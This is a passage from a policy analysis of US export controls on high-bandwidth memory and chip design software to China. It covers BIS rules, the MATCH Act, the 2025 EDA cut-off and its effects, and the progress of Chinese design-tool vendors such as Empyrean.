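The HBM control doesn't cover stacks that already share a package with a logic die, provided that the package's main function is processing. BIS classifies the whole package as a processor, under items 3A090.a or 3A090.b, if its TPP and performance density (TPP relative to the area of the logic dies) are high enough. The rules for AI chips therefore govern exports to China of the HBM3E in an Nvidia H200. A package with a weak processor might not meet those thresholds, so HBM that could be removed from such a package became a loophole. BIS closed one simple version of it by still counting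 HBM as HBM when it is attached only to a die that serves as its control interface.

### Foreign makers and Chinese buyers abroad

The control applies to Samsung and SK hynix through a foreign direct product rule, because both companies make their memory with American equipment. It also applies to Chinese companies abroad. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which can't legally buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

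Ownership also affects how BIS judges licence applications. BIS presumes denial for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and approval for most foreign-owned companies in China. Foreign companies can also send HBM to China for work on products that they will use elsewhere, under a temporary general licence set to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Tools for making HBM

Some controls already apply to HBM production in China. The December 2024 rules added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three related types of software, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The equipment includes machines that etch the holes for the vertical connections in an HBM stack, if they can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres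 a minute and with little variation across the wafer. Another control covers machines that thin the back of a wafer to expose these connections.

BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition set an 18 nm limit on half-pitch, a measure of how closely lines are packed on a die. The Congressional Research Service says CXMT reportedly recalculated its chip features to stay outside the controls.

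Under the new definition, DRAM is advanced if each memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the product stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. An 8 GB HBM2 stack holds 64 gigabits on about 92 mm², or about 0.7 gigabits per square millimetre. Stacking can make a product advanced even if each die uses older technology. Sellers need a licence for many tools if they know a Chinese factory will use them to make advanced DRAM. BIS said the new definition was meant to prevent future workarounds and wouldn't change the immediate effect of these controls.

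### The rule of November 2026

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. As an interim final rule, it applies immediately, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Exporters now need a licence for AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s or 86 Rubin chips, slightly more than one Rubin rack. Data centres that share work over a network count together. Operators already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until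 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media are exempt.

The data-centre control leaves out HBM (item 3A090.c). This probably makes little difference, because data centres buy HBM inside finished chips, which the control covers.

Other parts of the rule concern AI chips and the factories that make them:

- Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
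- Foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. For designers from China and other restricted countries, BIS has reduced the number of ways to overcome this presumption.
- BIS has formally withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it never enforced.

None of the changes in BIS's summary concerns EDA software. The foundry provision does affect Chinese chip designers, but by making it harder to have their chips made abroad. For HBM, the most relevant point is that BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which it relies on to control Korean HBM. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule still applies worldwide.

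### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, but BIS suspended it for a year that November, during trade talks with China. While the rule is suspended, a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named can often buy items that its parent can't.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the Affiliates Rule's suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. An assessment written before that date should count the rule as a possible addition to existing controls. If BIS doesn't extend the suspension again, the rule will become one of those controls, and EDA vendors will have to find out who owns their Chinese customers.

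### Who proposes what

A licence requirement for all EDA sales to China has a precedent but currently no prominent sponsor. BIS told EDA vendors in May 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July. The proposals in AI Frontiers don't address EDA and, by published accounts, neither do the chip measures now before Congress. Assessing a "broad EDA control" therefore requires first knowing whether it covers all customers or only some, whether it covers software updates and circuit blocks, and whether BIS would presume denial.

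The proposals on HBM are more specific. Most of those below come from the AI Frontiers commentary, and one overlaps with the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment.

| Proposal | Who makes it | Stated aim | Closest existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put CXMT on the Entity List | AI Frontiers | Make it harder for CXMT to buy the tools it needs for more and better HBM | Licence requirement for tools that sellers know will make advanced DRAM |
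| Control tools for hybrid bonding and related steps | AI Frontiers | Hold back future generations of Chinese HBM | Controls on etching machines for HBM |
| Stop the servicing of machines already in China | AI Frontiers, for ASML's lithography machines; Senate sponsors of the MATCH Act | Make the machines less useful over time; close a loophole | Limits on American support for advanced chip production |
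| Warn suppliers about removable HBM and investigate past sales | AI Frontiers | Stop buyers from taking HBM out of finished packages | Control on separate HBM stacks |

CXMT is already on a US list, but that list only bars the Department of War from doing business with it. BIS reportedly considered adding CXMT to the Entity List in May 2025 but seems to have shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons. If CXMT were on the Entity List, American suppliers would no longer have to work out which of its production lines make advanced DRAM.

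The effect on foreign suppliers would be smaller. BIS's newest foreign direct product rules largely exempt exporters in 33 countries, including Japan, where the toolmaker Tokyo Electron is based. AI Frontiers proposes that the United States persuade Japan to adopt matching restrictions, and withdraw the exemption as a last resort. South Korea isn't exempt, so the American rules would apply directly to its toolmakers.

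Hybrid bonding joins the dies in a stack directly, without the small solder bumps that usually connect them, which makes the stack thinner and reduces its power use. The December 2024 rules don't target hybrid bonding equipment. AI Frontiers would also restrict overlay metrology tools, which measure whether layers line up, and plasma dicing tools, which separate dies cleanly. Chinese firms can make HBM3 without hybrid bonding, so any effect of this proposal is more likely to appear in later generations.

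AI Frontiers recommends that BIS address removable HBM by issuing "red flag" warnings, which tell companies what should make them suspicious of an order. It also supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner that would reward people who report export violations. For any new control, AI Frontiers recommends that BIS give as little notice as possible, so that buyers can't stockpile, and that Congress raise the agency's budget by 60% to $303 million.

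### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, who led the Senate version, said it would stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they can't build themselves and would close loopholes for servicing and for particular companies (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The main foreign companies affected would be ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

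Under the original bill, US agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese facilities it covers. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with allied supplier countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If the talks failed, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' exports.

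By July, lawmakers were trying to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The final House text, released on 8 December 2026, includes all three: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Until the package becomes law, an assessor should treat it as a likely addition and keep it out of the baseline.

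The final version of the MATCH Act is weaker than the original. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that suppliers can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He also said the legislation would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, a subject the November rule already partly covers. The new equipment controls exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK hynix (Busan Ilbo, 2026, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외*).

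The MATCH Act is about equipment. The official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* refers to "certain semiconductor manufacturing equipment and components therefor". The committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), mentions design software in an opening statement of Congress's views, but that statement creates no licence requirement. Accounts of the final version describe restrictions on equipment but none on EDA software or HBM sales.

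The bill could still affect HBM indirectly, by limiting the machines that CXMT can buy. The original version named CXMT among the Chinese companies whose facilities it covered. How much these limits would slow CXMT depends on which machines the final list includes and how many the company has already stockpiled.

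## What happened when the United States cut off design software in 2025

For 40 days in 2025, Cadence needed a US licence to supply ordinary design software to anyone in China. Synopsys and Siemens came under the same restriction within days. This episode is the closest there has been to a test of a broad control on design software, but it was short, and most Chinese designers could keep working with the software they already had.

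### The letters and their withdrawal

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the deal was in China. The requirement also covered Chinese military end users in other countries. BIS cited the risk of military use, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* (2025). The two categories contain everyday design tools that vendors had been free to sell to most Chinese customers, so the requirement went much further than the 2022 rule on GAAFET software.

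Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens confirmed that it had received a similar notice. BIS had sent "is informed" letters, which bind only the companies that receive them. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) points out that such letters had traditionally named specific customers, and that applying one to every company in China was new. BIS published no rule and gave no notice period, so Chinese customers had little chance to prepare.

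The vendors cut off Chinese customers quickly, but not all at once. By 29 May, Chinese customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre but could still download Synopsys's, according to a source at a Chinese design company cited in Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). The next day Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales, services and new orders. It also shut Chinese customers out of its support website, according to an internal letter seen by Reuters and reported in Taipei Times (2025). The measures applied even to employees of foreign companies at sites in China.

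Synopsys called this its "initial interpretation" of the restrictions. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing Reuters, says that by mid-June the company had resumed selling circuit blocks and some hardware to existing customers. Its support website had reopened with limited access, but Synopsys still couldn't sell its main design tools or take on new customers.

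The restriction ended as part of a trade deal. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restriction as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports, and says that talks in London in June did not immediately ease it. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Siemens had restored full access by the next day, while Cadence and Synopsys were still restoring it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys.

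### What stops at once and what decays

A vendor can't take back a program that already runs on a customer's own computers. Kirkland & Ellis concluded that the letters didn't affect such installations but did prohibit updates, patches and other services. How soon a designer is affected depends on what the vendor has withheld.

| What the vendor withholds | When the designer feels it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
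| New orders and downloads | At once | The firm can't add tools, users or circuit blocks |
| Support staff and documents | At the next serious problem | Engineers must find their own way round it |
| Patches and new versions | Over months | Faults remain, and the tools fall behind newer processes |
| Licence keys | On the renewal date, usually within a year | The program stops working |
| Help with new foundry data files | When the foundry changes its process | Old software may misread the new files or reject them |

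How long Chinese firms could keep using Synopsys's tools depended mainly on licence keys. Synopsys's contracts typically run for two to three and a half years, but customers get a new key each year, according to TrendForce, which cites the Chinese website Mydrivers. Export controls treat a key like the program it unlocks, so Synopsys would have needed an export licence to send the next one, even in the middle of a contract. Mydrivers's inference that Chinese firms could use the tools at least until their contracts ended is therefore probably too optimistic.

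A short ban can reveal little of this because few annual keys expire while it lasts. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9% of annual keys (34 ÷ 365) would expire during a 34-day ban. Half would expire during a six-month ban, and all of them during a one-year ban.

Foundry data files go out of date more slowly. A designer who already has a working process design kit and a matching version of the software can finish a chip on that process. But when the foundry revises its design rules or introduces a new process, the designer needs new files, which EDA vendors normally help to prepare. A Chinese foundry could write new files for old American software, but it would have to find and fix any errors without the vendor's engineers.

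An unlicensed copy of the software with its key check disabled can still simulate, synthesise and lay out a chip as well as that version ever could, but its user can't get the vendor to fix faults, add support for a new process or supply new circuit blocks. Unlicensed copies are therefore most useful for established processes such as SMIC's 7 nm, and become less useful as the process changes. They also can't replace an emulator, which is a physical machine as well as software. Nobody has a reliable count of how many Chinese firms use unlicensed copies.

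### What the vendors lost

Cadence's accounts show a dip followed by a much larger rise. The company publishes China's share of its revenue to the nearest percentage point, in Cadence's *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025) and in its next quarterly release, Cadence (2025). Multiplying that share by total revenue gives approximate sales in China:

| Quarter of 2025 | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
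|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1,242 million | 11% | $137 million |
| April to June | $1,275 million | 9% | $115 million |
| July to September | $1,339 million | 18% | $241 million |

Cadence's revenue from China fell by about $22 million from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, when the cut-off began. In the third quarter it was about $104 million above its first-quarter level, so most of the missing sales were probably only postponed. John Wall, Cadence's chief financial officer, said the company had left a number of Chinese bookings out of its order backlog at the end of June because of the restrictions, and that it was hard to know what revenue would have been without the restrictions, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

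Some of the rebound may have been stockpiling. Customers can't stockpile annual license keys, but they can buy emulators early, and Cadence had record hardware sales in the third quarter. The company doesn't disclose how much of that hardware went to China.

The effect on Synopsys is harder to isolate. In its quarter from May to July, which included the whole cut-off, revenue from design software and hardware rose 23% from a year earlier, while revenue from circuit blocks fell 8% to $428 million. Total revenue was $1.74 billion, below the $1.77 billion that analysts expected (Chang and Chen, 2025, *Synopsys' IP business underperforms in 3QFY25, announces 10% workforce reduction*).

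Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed the weak sales of circuit blocks on the export restrictions, problems at a large foundry customer and the company's own product decisions, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Earnings Call Transcript*. An analyst on the same call put the shortfall at about $120 million. Synopsys didn't say how much of that came from China, so the whole amount can't be attributed to the cut-off.

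There are two reasons to think that China's part was modest. First, Cadence faced the same restriction, yet its circuit-block business grew by more than 25% in the quarter to June. Second, Synopsys's revenue from China had already fallen 29% year on year in the quarter before the letters arrived, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* (2025). In the quarter of the cut-off, that revenue was higher than in the previous quarter.

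### What Chinese designers did

The best evidence of disruption in China comes from Ghazi, who said the restrictions had disrupted design starts there. Customers wondered whether to make multiyear commitments to Synopsys, and whether they could finish a chip once they had started it. He said these doubts outlasted the restriction, which he put at six weeks.

Ghazi had a commercial reason to stress causes outside the company's control, but the doubts he described are plausible. A firm that loses its tools halfway through a design may have to repeat months of work in other software, which would cost more than delaying a new project.

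No specific Chinese chip is publicly known to have been late because of the cut-off. That is weak evidence that none was, since design firms rarely announce their schedules or explain delays. A firm could also make up a few weeks lost at the start of a project before the chip reached the market.

### Why six weeks says little about a lasting ban

The ban ended before most license keys expired, before foundries had time to introduce new processes, and before Chinese firms had to decide whether to switch to other tools. Multiplying the losses from those weeks by the length of a longer ban would therefore probably underestimate its early effect. Losses would rise sharply as keys ran out during the first year.

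The same method could overestimate the effect in later years. Customers have good reason to wait out a restriction they expect to end, but will look for substitutes if they expect it to last. A Chinese firm that stops paying Synopsys may have abandoned its chip, moved to Chinese software or kept using an old copy, and sales figures can't distinguish between these outcomes.

The cut-off was also a poor test of the effect on AI chips, because vendors already needed a licence to supply Huawei or anyone they knew was designing an advanced-node chip for production in China. The new restriction mainly affected other customers, such as designers of older chips and Chinese firms that have their chips made abroad. If BIS imposed it again, Huawei's lawful access to American design software would hardly change.

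### Huawei's longer loss of access

Huawei has faced a longer cutoff. It has been on the Entity List since May 2019 and has gone more than six years without lawful purchases of American EDA software, but it has still designed competitive phone processors and large AI chips. In August 2023 it released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7 nm process, and the Ascend 950 followed in 2026.

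It is less clear which tools Huawei used, because it hasn't published a list. In March 2023, Huawei and several Chinese software firms announced design tools for processes of 14 nm and older, according to a summary by Caixin Global. The 7 nm phone chip went on sale five months later, so its design must have begun well before the announcement. Huawei probably relied at least partly on American software bought before 2019 or obtained by other means.

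A listed organisation can get American software through an alias, as the National University of Defense Technology did with Cadence's design tools. BIS found that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary broke the rules 56 times between 2015 and 2020 by selling or lending design tools and technology to the university under the name "Central South CAD Center". Cadence said the Chinese sales that investigators examined, from 2015 to 2021, totalled about $45 million.

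A countrywide licence requirement would make a false name less useful inside China, because every Chinese buyer would need a licence. It might affect Huawei in this way, even though the company is already listed. Buyers could still try to use a front company in another country.

Huawei is also unusual in having had years of experience with American tools, a large engineering staff and enough money to help develop replacements. A smaller designer that lost the same access might give up. Nobody can tell from Huawei's record how much sooner its chips would have appeared, or how much better they would have been, with current American software. Poorer design tools may explain some of Nvidia's lead beyond what transistor density and die area account for, but there is no good way to measure how much.

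### The October threat and business since then

The United States threatened to restrict software again three months after BIS withdrew the letters. On 10 October 2025, after China had tightened its controls on rare earths, President Trump said he would impose export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He didn't define the term, which could have covered far more than EDA. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the controls never took effect.

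Despite the threat, Cadence raised its forecast for 2025 revenue growth to about 14% on 27 October. But the threat gave Chinese customers another reason to doubt that their supply was secure. In June 2026, the ESD Alliance still told exporters to watch for an extension of the "Busan Agreement".

Synopsys and Cadence still sell design software, circuit blocks and emulators in China, subject to the limits on advanced-node design and listed customers. Cadence's chief executive said in July 2025 that China's share of revenue might stay about the same or fall slightly in the long run, because other markets were growing faster.

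In September 2026 Synopsys agreed with OpenAI to develop a specialised AI model for chip design. It is also exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for Chinese customers, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. A future cut-off could take away AI design assistants as well as the software that Chinese firms lost in 2025.

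## How far Chinese design software can replace American tools

Chinese firms now sell software for nearly every step of chip design, but nobody has publicly shown that Chinese tools alone can design a 7 nm AI chip. The weakest step is placement and routing, which lays out the gates and wires on the die. Empyrean, China's largest vendor of chip design software, listed no tool for this step among its products in mid-2025. In October 2026 it was still buying stakes in companies that make one.

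Cutting off American design software stops being effective once Chinese tools can replace it, so assessing the controls requires estimating when that will happen. Empyrean's own 2022 forecast gave too early a date.

### What counts as evidence

A vendor may claim that its tool supports a process node when the tool can do little more than read the foundry's files. A foundry's certification is better evidence, because the foundry has checked the tool's results for that process. The best evidence is a chip in mass production, provided its designers disclose which tool did which step. Designers can run a new tool alongside an established one, so a finished chip may not show that the new tool could do the work alone.

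Claims about Chinese design software can differ widely from the vendors' own filings. SemiWiki, an industry website, credits Empyrean (华大九天) with "full 7 nm digital flows" in 2023. A full flow at any node requires placement and routing, but the company's half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025), doesn't include it among the twelve kinds of digital design tool it names.

The summary of its next annual report, 华大九天's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), lists foundry certifications for three tools:

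- ALPS, a circuit simulator, at 8, 5 and 4 nm
- Patron, which checks the power supply to each transistor, at 14 nm
- Argus, which checks a layout against the factory's rules and the circuit diagram, at 28 nm

The 4 nm certification is weak evidence that Chinese software can design AI chips. ALPS calculates voltages and currents transistor by transistor, which suits analog circuits, memory cells and the blocks that connect a chip to its memory. But most of an AI chip's logic die is digital, and software assembles it from far too many standard gates for that method to handle. SMIC would also have to do its own checks, because the certification probably came from Samsung. The 8 nm process is Samsung's, and DIGITIMES reported in January 2023 that Empyrean had become a partner of Samsung's foundry by charging less.

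### The design flow, step by step

| Step | Chinese tools | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Empyrean Hima Sim, X-Epic | Vendors' statements | A public record on large AI chips |
| Other verification | S2C, X-Epic, Empyrean HimaFormal | S2C's long commercial record | A public record on large AI chips |
| Logic synthesis | Empyrean, Easy-Logic | Nearly 100 design firms have used Easy-Logic's optimiser | A certification at an advanced node |
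| Placement and routing | Xinxingji AmazeSys, Yifang Lianchuang | Checks by Chinese design firms | Performance at the international level |
| Timing signoff | Empyrean Hima Time | Vendor's statement | A foundry certification |
| Physical checks | Empyrean Argus | Certification at 28 nm; thousands of chips, by Empyrean's count | A certification at 7 nm |
| Packaging design | Empyrean Storm and Argus 3DIC, Xpeedic | Several packaging projects, according to Empyrean | Named chips in production |

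Simulation and most other verification take place before the foundry's process matters, so a Chinese vendor can compete in these areas without a foundry's help. X-Epic sells simulators, formal tools, emulators and prototyping systems, which imitate a design on programmable chips, according to Slkor's *Overview of Chinese EDA Companies* (2025), a blog post by a chip supplier. DIGITIMES reported that UniVista, a Shanghai vendor, partnered with Empyrean in 2023 to build a simulation platform for chips that mix digital and analog circuits. A designer can also switch gradually by running the same tests in a Chinese and an American simulator and comparing the results, but switching risks missing bugs that only the better tool would have caught.

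Synthesis is harder to match. Synopsys launched the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987, according to Wong and colleagues, and has improved it for almost four decades. Empyrean has a synthesis tool but acknowledged in November 2026 that it was weak in logic optimisation, which reworks a network of gates so that it does the same job faster or in less space.

*瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪* (陈, 2026) reports on an October 2026 filing in which Empyrean said that Chinese vendors of placement and routing software have gone from having no product to having one, but still trail the international level. Empyrean described AmazeSys, made by Xinxingji, as China's first fully home-grown placement and routing tool. Well-known Chinese design firms have tested and accepted Xinxingji's tools, and the company works closely with the main Chinese foundries. The filing does not specify a process node.

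Empyrean launched its timing signoff tool, Hima Time, in the first half of 2025. The company claims the tool is as accurate as the industry's leading product and 30% faster. Trust in the tool matters more than its speed, because a timing error it misses can ruin a chip that has already taken months to manufacture.

Argus, the physical checker, has the best production record. Empyrean says leading Chinese foundries use it as their standard design-rule checker and that it has helped approve thousands of chips. The company doesn't break these down by node, so most may be older designs. SMIC's newest process is much more advanced than 28 nm. TechInsights' *Unlock China's Tech Market* confirms that SMIC used its N+3 process for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, but taking a chip apart can't reveal which software its designers used.

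American vendors have less of a head start in packaging software, which is a newer field. Empyrean says it has the only complete Chinese toolset for designing and checking stacked chips, and that its packaging platform can handle AI chips made of several dies. Chinese designers have had a strong reason to try Empyrean's tools since BIS restricted American software of this kind in December 2024.

Huawei may be further along than any of these vendors, but it publishes little. The tools it and its partners announced in 2023 were only for 14 nm and older processes. 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026), a digest of stockbrokers' notes, says that Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, uses Empyrean's software, but doesn't specify for which steps.

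Qiyunfang, a company linked to the Chinese equipment maker SiCarrier, drew attention in October 2025 with two design programs. They are for circuit diagrams and circuit boards, so they don't fill a gap in China's tools for designing the chip itself.

Memory makers depend less on American tools than logic chip designers do. Engineers draw a memory cell largely by hand and repeat it across the die, which avoids the large-scale placement and routing that a logic die needs. Empyrean has a complete toolset for DRAM and flash, and says leading memory companies use it widely. A broad export control on EDA software would therefore probably hurt Chinese AI chip designers more than Chinese HBM makers.

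### Why one missing step matters so much

The steps of chip design depend on each other. If a designer uses an American tool for placement and routing and Chinese software for everything else, the designer can't turn a new network of gates into a layout once the American tool's licence key expires. The Chinese timing and physical checkers then have no new layout to check.

Designers also repeat the design steps many times. Placement software estimates how long each signal will take, and the timing tool then calculates it more precisely. If the two results differ, the designer has to correct paths that were already good enough, or leave a safety margin that makes the chip slower. Engineers have spent years making the results of the leading American tools match. Empyrean says it wants a full set of its own tools because tools from one vendor share data more easily and give more consistent results.

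"Coverage" percentages can overstate how far Chinese software can replace American tools, because they count types of tool. A minor utility weighs as much as placement and routing, and a poor tool as much as a good one. Empyrean says it covers 80% of the main types of digital design tool. In October 2026 its chairman, Liu Weiping, said that coverage for the Chinese industry as a whole had risen from under 30% to 85%, according to 东方财富网's *华大九天刘伟平：国产EDA工具覆盖率已提升到85%* (2026). He added that the industry still couldn't support the whole chain and that some tools needed to perform better.

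A complete but inferior set of design tools could also reduce the number of working chips China makes. For example, if weaker placement software made a 400 mm² logic die 10% larger, fewer dies would fit on each wafer and, on Epoch AI's yield assumption, the share that work would fall from about 35% to 32%. The foundry would get about 18% fewer working dies from each wafer.

### Sales and market share

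Empyrean's sales have grown steadily, but they did not surge after the American cut-off of 2025.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,010 | 27% |
| 2024 | 1,222 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,325 | 8% |
| January to September 2026 | 960 | 19% |

Growth slowed in the same year that Chinese customers learned they could suddenly lose American software. The cut-off was short, and design firms rarely change tools in the middle of a project, so some of the effect may have come later. Growth picked up in 2026, which is consistent with a delayed effect but doesn't prove it.

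Empyrean is still small. Its 2025 revenue was about $199 million, or 1% of the $18 billion world market that Kundojjala and colleagues describe. This assumes about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the Easy-Logic purchase price, which *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps* (Li, 2026) gives in both currencies. Brokers cited in the 中财网 digest put Empyrean's share at 1.5%, which would rank it sixth in the world.

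Empyrean's share of the Chinese market is larger. In *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker Galaxy Securities, 吴 and 胡 (2025) forecast that this market would grow by 20% in 2026 to 22.2 billion yuan. That implies 18.5 billion yuan in 2025, of which Empyrean's revenue would be about 7%. Its true share is a little lower because it also sells abroad, where it earned 11% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. TrendForce put China's self-sufficiency in design software, counting all Chinese vendors, at just over 10% in 2024.

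If the Galaxy forecast is right, Empyrean has grown about as fast as its home market in 2026 and hasn't taken share from American vendors.

The other listed vendors' results show no sudden shift either. Primarius, which specialises in transistor models and circuit simulation, increased its revenue by 10% in the first half of 2026 and lost 6.7 million yuan, according to 证券时报's *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026). Semitronix's revenue grew 39% to 341 million yuan, but it also sells test equipment, so not all of that growth came from software.

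Developing the missing tools is expensive for companies of this size. Empyrean spent 411 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, or 73% of its revenue. It made a small profit over the first nine months, but only with 53 million yuan in government subsidies.

### What Empyrean bought in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Empyrean announced three deals, each aimed at a weak point in its digital tools.

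| Announced | Company | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Xinxingji | Placement and routing | 149 million yuan for a 6.9% stake |
| 1 November | Easy-Logic | Logic optimisation | 219 million yuan for 50.4%, raising its stake to 73.9% |
| 13 November | HyperS2C | Prototyping and emulation | Joint lead investor in a 500-million-yuan funding round |

The Easy-Logic deal gives Empyrean control of the company, so it can build Easy-Logic's optimiser into its own software. Easy-Logic brings a complete research team, including winners of international EDA algorithm contests. It is also tiny, with revenue of 32 million yuan in 2025 and a loss of 19 million, according to 张 (2026), in *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天，拟出资不超2.2亿元控股“专精特新中小企业”奇捷科技 股价较年内高点回撤37%*.

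Two verification companies, S2C and Yake Hongyu, merged to form HyperS2C. S2C has worked in the field for 21 years and was one of the first three companies in the world to sell prototyping tools. 王 (2026) reports in *AI算力需求爆发催生EDA产业整合潮再起* that the merger took more than a year to arrange.

The weakest deal is for the most important step, placement and routing. Empyrean's 6.9% stake in Xinxingji doesn't let it direct the company's work or merge its code. Empyrean has also owned 7.1% of another placement-and-routing firm, Yifang Lianchuang, since 2023, and that investment hadn't closed the gap three years later. The new deal values Xinxingji at about 2.2 billion yuan, five times as much as Easy-Logic, which shows how scarce these tools are.

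American and European vendors are also buying companies, on a much larger scale. Empyrean's two share purchases total about $55 million, while Synopsys paid $35 billion for Ansys in 2025. Siemens announced in November 2026 that it would buy the verification firm Breker.

### How long a full Chinese flow could take

Gao reported in September 2022 that Empyrean expected to complete its core digital design tools by around 2025. By mid-2025 it had nearly 80% of the main types. More than a year later, it was still looking outside the company for placement and routing tools.

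Empyrean raised money in 2022 to build synthesis and verification tools, but in March 2024 its board postponed the completion date to September 2025. The company explained that customers wanted faster, more complete tools, and that some products depended on advanced processes that were still changing. By June 2025 it had spent 574 million yuan on the project, slightly more than the whole budget.

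Stockbrokers have also been optimistic. The 中财网 digest describes Empyrean's full flow as imminent and forecasts annual revenue growth of more than 40% from 2026. To reach 40% in 2026, Empyrean would need about 895 million yuan of revenue in the fourth quarter, 72% more than a year earlier. Its revenue grew 30% in the third quarter.

A rough estimate puts the first commercial 7 nm chip designed only with Chinese tools between late 2028 and late 2030. This assumes that a Chinese foundry needs one to two years to prepare and certify its 7 nm files for a full set of Chinese tools, and that a customer then needs another one to two years to design a chip and bring it into production. It also assumes that the placement software needs no major rework.

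Huawei could replace American tools with its own earlier, since SMIC already makes its 7 nm chips. Most other designers would take longer because they lack Huawei's engineers and would wait for another company to switch first. Newer manufacturing processes would add more time because each needs new foundry files.

Hiring won't speed up the replacement of American tools much. Empyrean says it takes about ten years to train an EDA developer, from university research to professional practice. The company had 1,128 research and technical staff in June 2026, 179 more than a year earlier.

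Foundry certifications are one way to test forecasts of when Chinese tools will be ready. If they are to be ready by 2028, foundries should start certifying them for placement and routing, timing signoff and physical checks at 7 nm in 2027. If the software companies announce only more "coverage", the 2028 forecast is probably too early.

In 2026 Huawei proposed "logic folding", which arranges circuits in vertical layers so that signals travel shorter distances. This could change how Chinese tools compare with American ones. Liu told 杨 (2026), in *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径*, that the technique needs a new set of design tools. American vendors can't freely sell Huawei such tools, so Empyrean has a chance to develop the tools with Huawei, their main customer. But folded chips still need placement, routing and timing checks, now in three dimensions.

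### Whether AI shortens the wait

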